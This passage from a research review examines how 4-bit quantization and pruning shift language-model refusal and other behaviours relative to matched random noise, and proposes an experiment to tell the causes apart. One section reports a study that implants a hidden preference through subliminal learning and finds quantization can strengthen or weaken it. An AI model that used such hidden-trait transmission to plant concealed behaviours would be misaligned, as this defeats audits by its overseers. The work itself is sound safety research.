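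*Q-WAM* (2026) applies the idea to rounding in a model that controls a robot. The directions that matter most for the robot's actions contained 3.1% of the 4-bit error's squared length, the share expected by chance. But that 3.1% accounted for 97% of the estimated damage to the actions. If refusal works similarly, rounding error could do most of its harm through safety directions even when it isn't concentrated in them. However, the damage is an estimate from the sensitivity matrix, and results for robot movements may not carry over to refusal.

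Sharpness can predict how widely a behaviour will vary under errors of a given size, but predicting the direction of the change requires the actual error, as in the slope calculation $h^\top d$ proposed earlier. A fair comparison would score all seven predictors on the same checkpoints from unseen families, with a forecast of no change as the baseline.

### Comparisons with random noise so far

Several researchers have already compared compression with random changes to the weights, which tests whether anything about compression is special.

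Compression seems to affect token choices on ordinary text much as random noise does. Almeida Felicio found that, at equal KL divergence, each compression method moved the gap between the two leading tokens 0.92 to 1.01 times as far as random noise did. But this result does not extend to particular behaviours, because accuracy can differ widely between checkpoints with equal flips.

Kaya's six random errors had a small average effect on refusal, but their individual effects varied widely. They changed Llama's compliance by −7.3, −6.0, −1.0, +0.3, +0.8 and +6.5 points, compared with −10.3 for real 4-bit rounding. The effect therefore depends on the exact error, but it is less clear that rounding errors differ in kind from random ones. The real rounding error lowered compliance the most of the seven, but it would have a one-in-seven chance of doing so even if it were no different from a random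 error.

Kaya cites two other comparisons. Gong and colleagues (2024) found that noise and quantisation had similar effects on general performance in some model families but not in others. Razan and Shivam (2026) examined the first token of a reply and found that noise predicted fewer changed refusal decisions than actually occurred, and that the refusals that broke were the weakest in the original model.

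Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, studied a harmless behaviour they had implanted, a preference for pandas. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a copy of the model that had been told to prefer pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the fine-tuned model still acquired the preference, an effect known as subliminal learning. Other models learned it from text that openly discussed pandas. Masud and Shefa then applied two 4-bit quantization methods that use no calibration data, NF4 and HQQ. The table gives the average probability of answering "panda" when asked for a favourite animal.

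| Training | 16 bits | HQQ, 4 bits | NF4, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda-lover's number sequences | 54.5% | 63.9% | 28.7% |
| Text about pandas | 51.0% | 50.8% | 52.2% |
| Neutral number sequences | 17.3% | 16.9% | 18.1% |

The two methods made errors of almost the same size, but one strengthened the hidden preference and the other roughly halved it. Shuffling HQQ's errors among nearby weights changed the preference to between 0.2 and 1.6 times its original strength, measured relative to the neutral models. Calibration data cannot explain any of this. Both methods kept over 99% of the fine-tuning update, as expected from the earlier calculation for small updates, so losing the update to rounding is not what weakened the preference.

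The openly taught preference barely moved, although it started at nearly the same average rate. So a behaviour's average rate is not enough to judge how fragile it is. An average of 51% could come from prompts that are all near even odds, or from a mixture of prompts with nearly certain answers, and the mixture would be much more stable. The hidden preference might also change more for the same change in the weights. These results cover one preference in one model, with two runs for each kind of training.

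### A matched-noise experiment

A fuller experiment, which is a proposal here, would use noise to forecast the effects of compression on many behaviours. It has four steps:

1. Add random noise of several sizes to each original model, and measure how far each behaviour moves and how large the KL on general text becomes.
2. Compress the same models with plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, magnitude pruning and Wanda, using several calibration samples where the method needs one.
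3. For each compressed checkpoint, make at least 19 noisy copies with the same KL on general text.
4. Compare the checkpoint's behaviour with theirs.

If a checkpoint behaves no differently from 19 noisy copies, it has a 5% chance of showing the largest fall in refusals of the 20 models. A test for changes in both directions needs 39 noisy copies to keep that chance at 5%.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) builds a control by measuring the typical size of the rounding error in each group of 64 weights and replacing the error with random noise of that size. The noise still differs from the rounding error in some ways, since 4-bit rounding sets 16% of the weights to exactly zero and the noise does not. For pruning, a useful extra control is to reverse the sign of the error, which doubles each weight that pruning would delete.

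#### Why the noise should match KL

Comparing compression error with noise of the same size works for plain rounding but not for GPTQ, whose errors partly cancel on text like its calibration data. Suppose GPTQ's KL is a tenth of the noise's on web text but half of it on harmful requests. GPTQ then looks better than noise on both. KL grows with the square of the change, so matching GPTQ's KL on web text means shrinking the noise to about a third of its size. On harmful requests, GPTQ's KL is then five times the noise's, and its typical shift is about 2.2 times as large. Matching KL on web text therefore shows when GPTQ protects web text better than refusals.

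The first step also provides a forecast of how far generic noise should move a refusal rate. Suppose noise with a KL of 0.01 typically shifts the log-odds of refusal by 0.25 in either direction. At a KL of 0.04, the typical shift should be 0.5. A refusal rate of 73% would then usually end up between 62% and 82%, while a rate of 99.8% would hardly move. If a checkpoint with that KL dropped from 73% to 38%, its log-odds would have shifted by 1.5, three times the typical amount, and something other than generic noise would probably be responsible.

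#### What each result would mean

The experiment could separate three explanations for a changed behaviour: general damage to the model, weak margins in the original model, and calibration data that covers the behaviour poorly.

| Explanation | Shift in log-odds, compared with matched noise | What moves most | Effect of adding the behaviour's prompts to the calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | about the same | everything, as KL rises | small |
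| Weak margins | about the same | prompts near even odds | small |
| Neglect by calibration data | larger, but only for methods that use such data | behaviours missing from the data | shift shrinks to the noise level |

The first two explanations can both be true. The comparison with noise cannot separate them, but they predict changes on different prompts. If weak margins are the cause, log-odds should shift by similar amounts for blatant and borderline requests, but only the borderline ones should often change from refusal to answer.

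*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) favours the third explanation, arguing that the error quantisers minimise gives no signal about behaviour. That describes the objective correctly, but the lack of a term for behaviour does not show that behaviours suffer more than anything else. The matched noise would test whether they do, because it has no term for refusal either.

A fourth possible result is that plain rounding, which uses no calibration data, regularly moves a behaviour further than almost all the noisy copies do. The cause would then have to be some pattern in the rounding errors themselves. Shuffling the errors would help to find it. Kaya's results for Llama hint at such a pattern, but they include too few random errors to establish one.

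The experiment should include capabilities as comparison behaviours. If GPTQ shifts refusal twice as far as matched noise does, but also shifts school mathematics and programming twice as far, its calibration data has left out everything unlike web text, including refusal. A claim that compression specifically harms safety requires a larger excess over matched noise for refusal than for capabilities with similar margins. In Chen and colleagues' noise tests, programming failed before refusal in two of the three models, which is a reason for caution about such a claim.

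*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) also used noise of several sizes to test programming, but added it to both original and quantised models. The quantised models usually withstood it better. This comparison doesn't show whether an original model's response to noise predicts how quantisation will affect that model. The proposed experiment would test this for capabilities and behaviours together.
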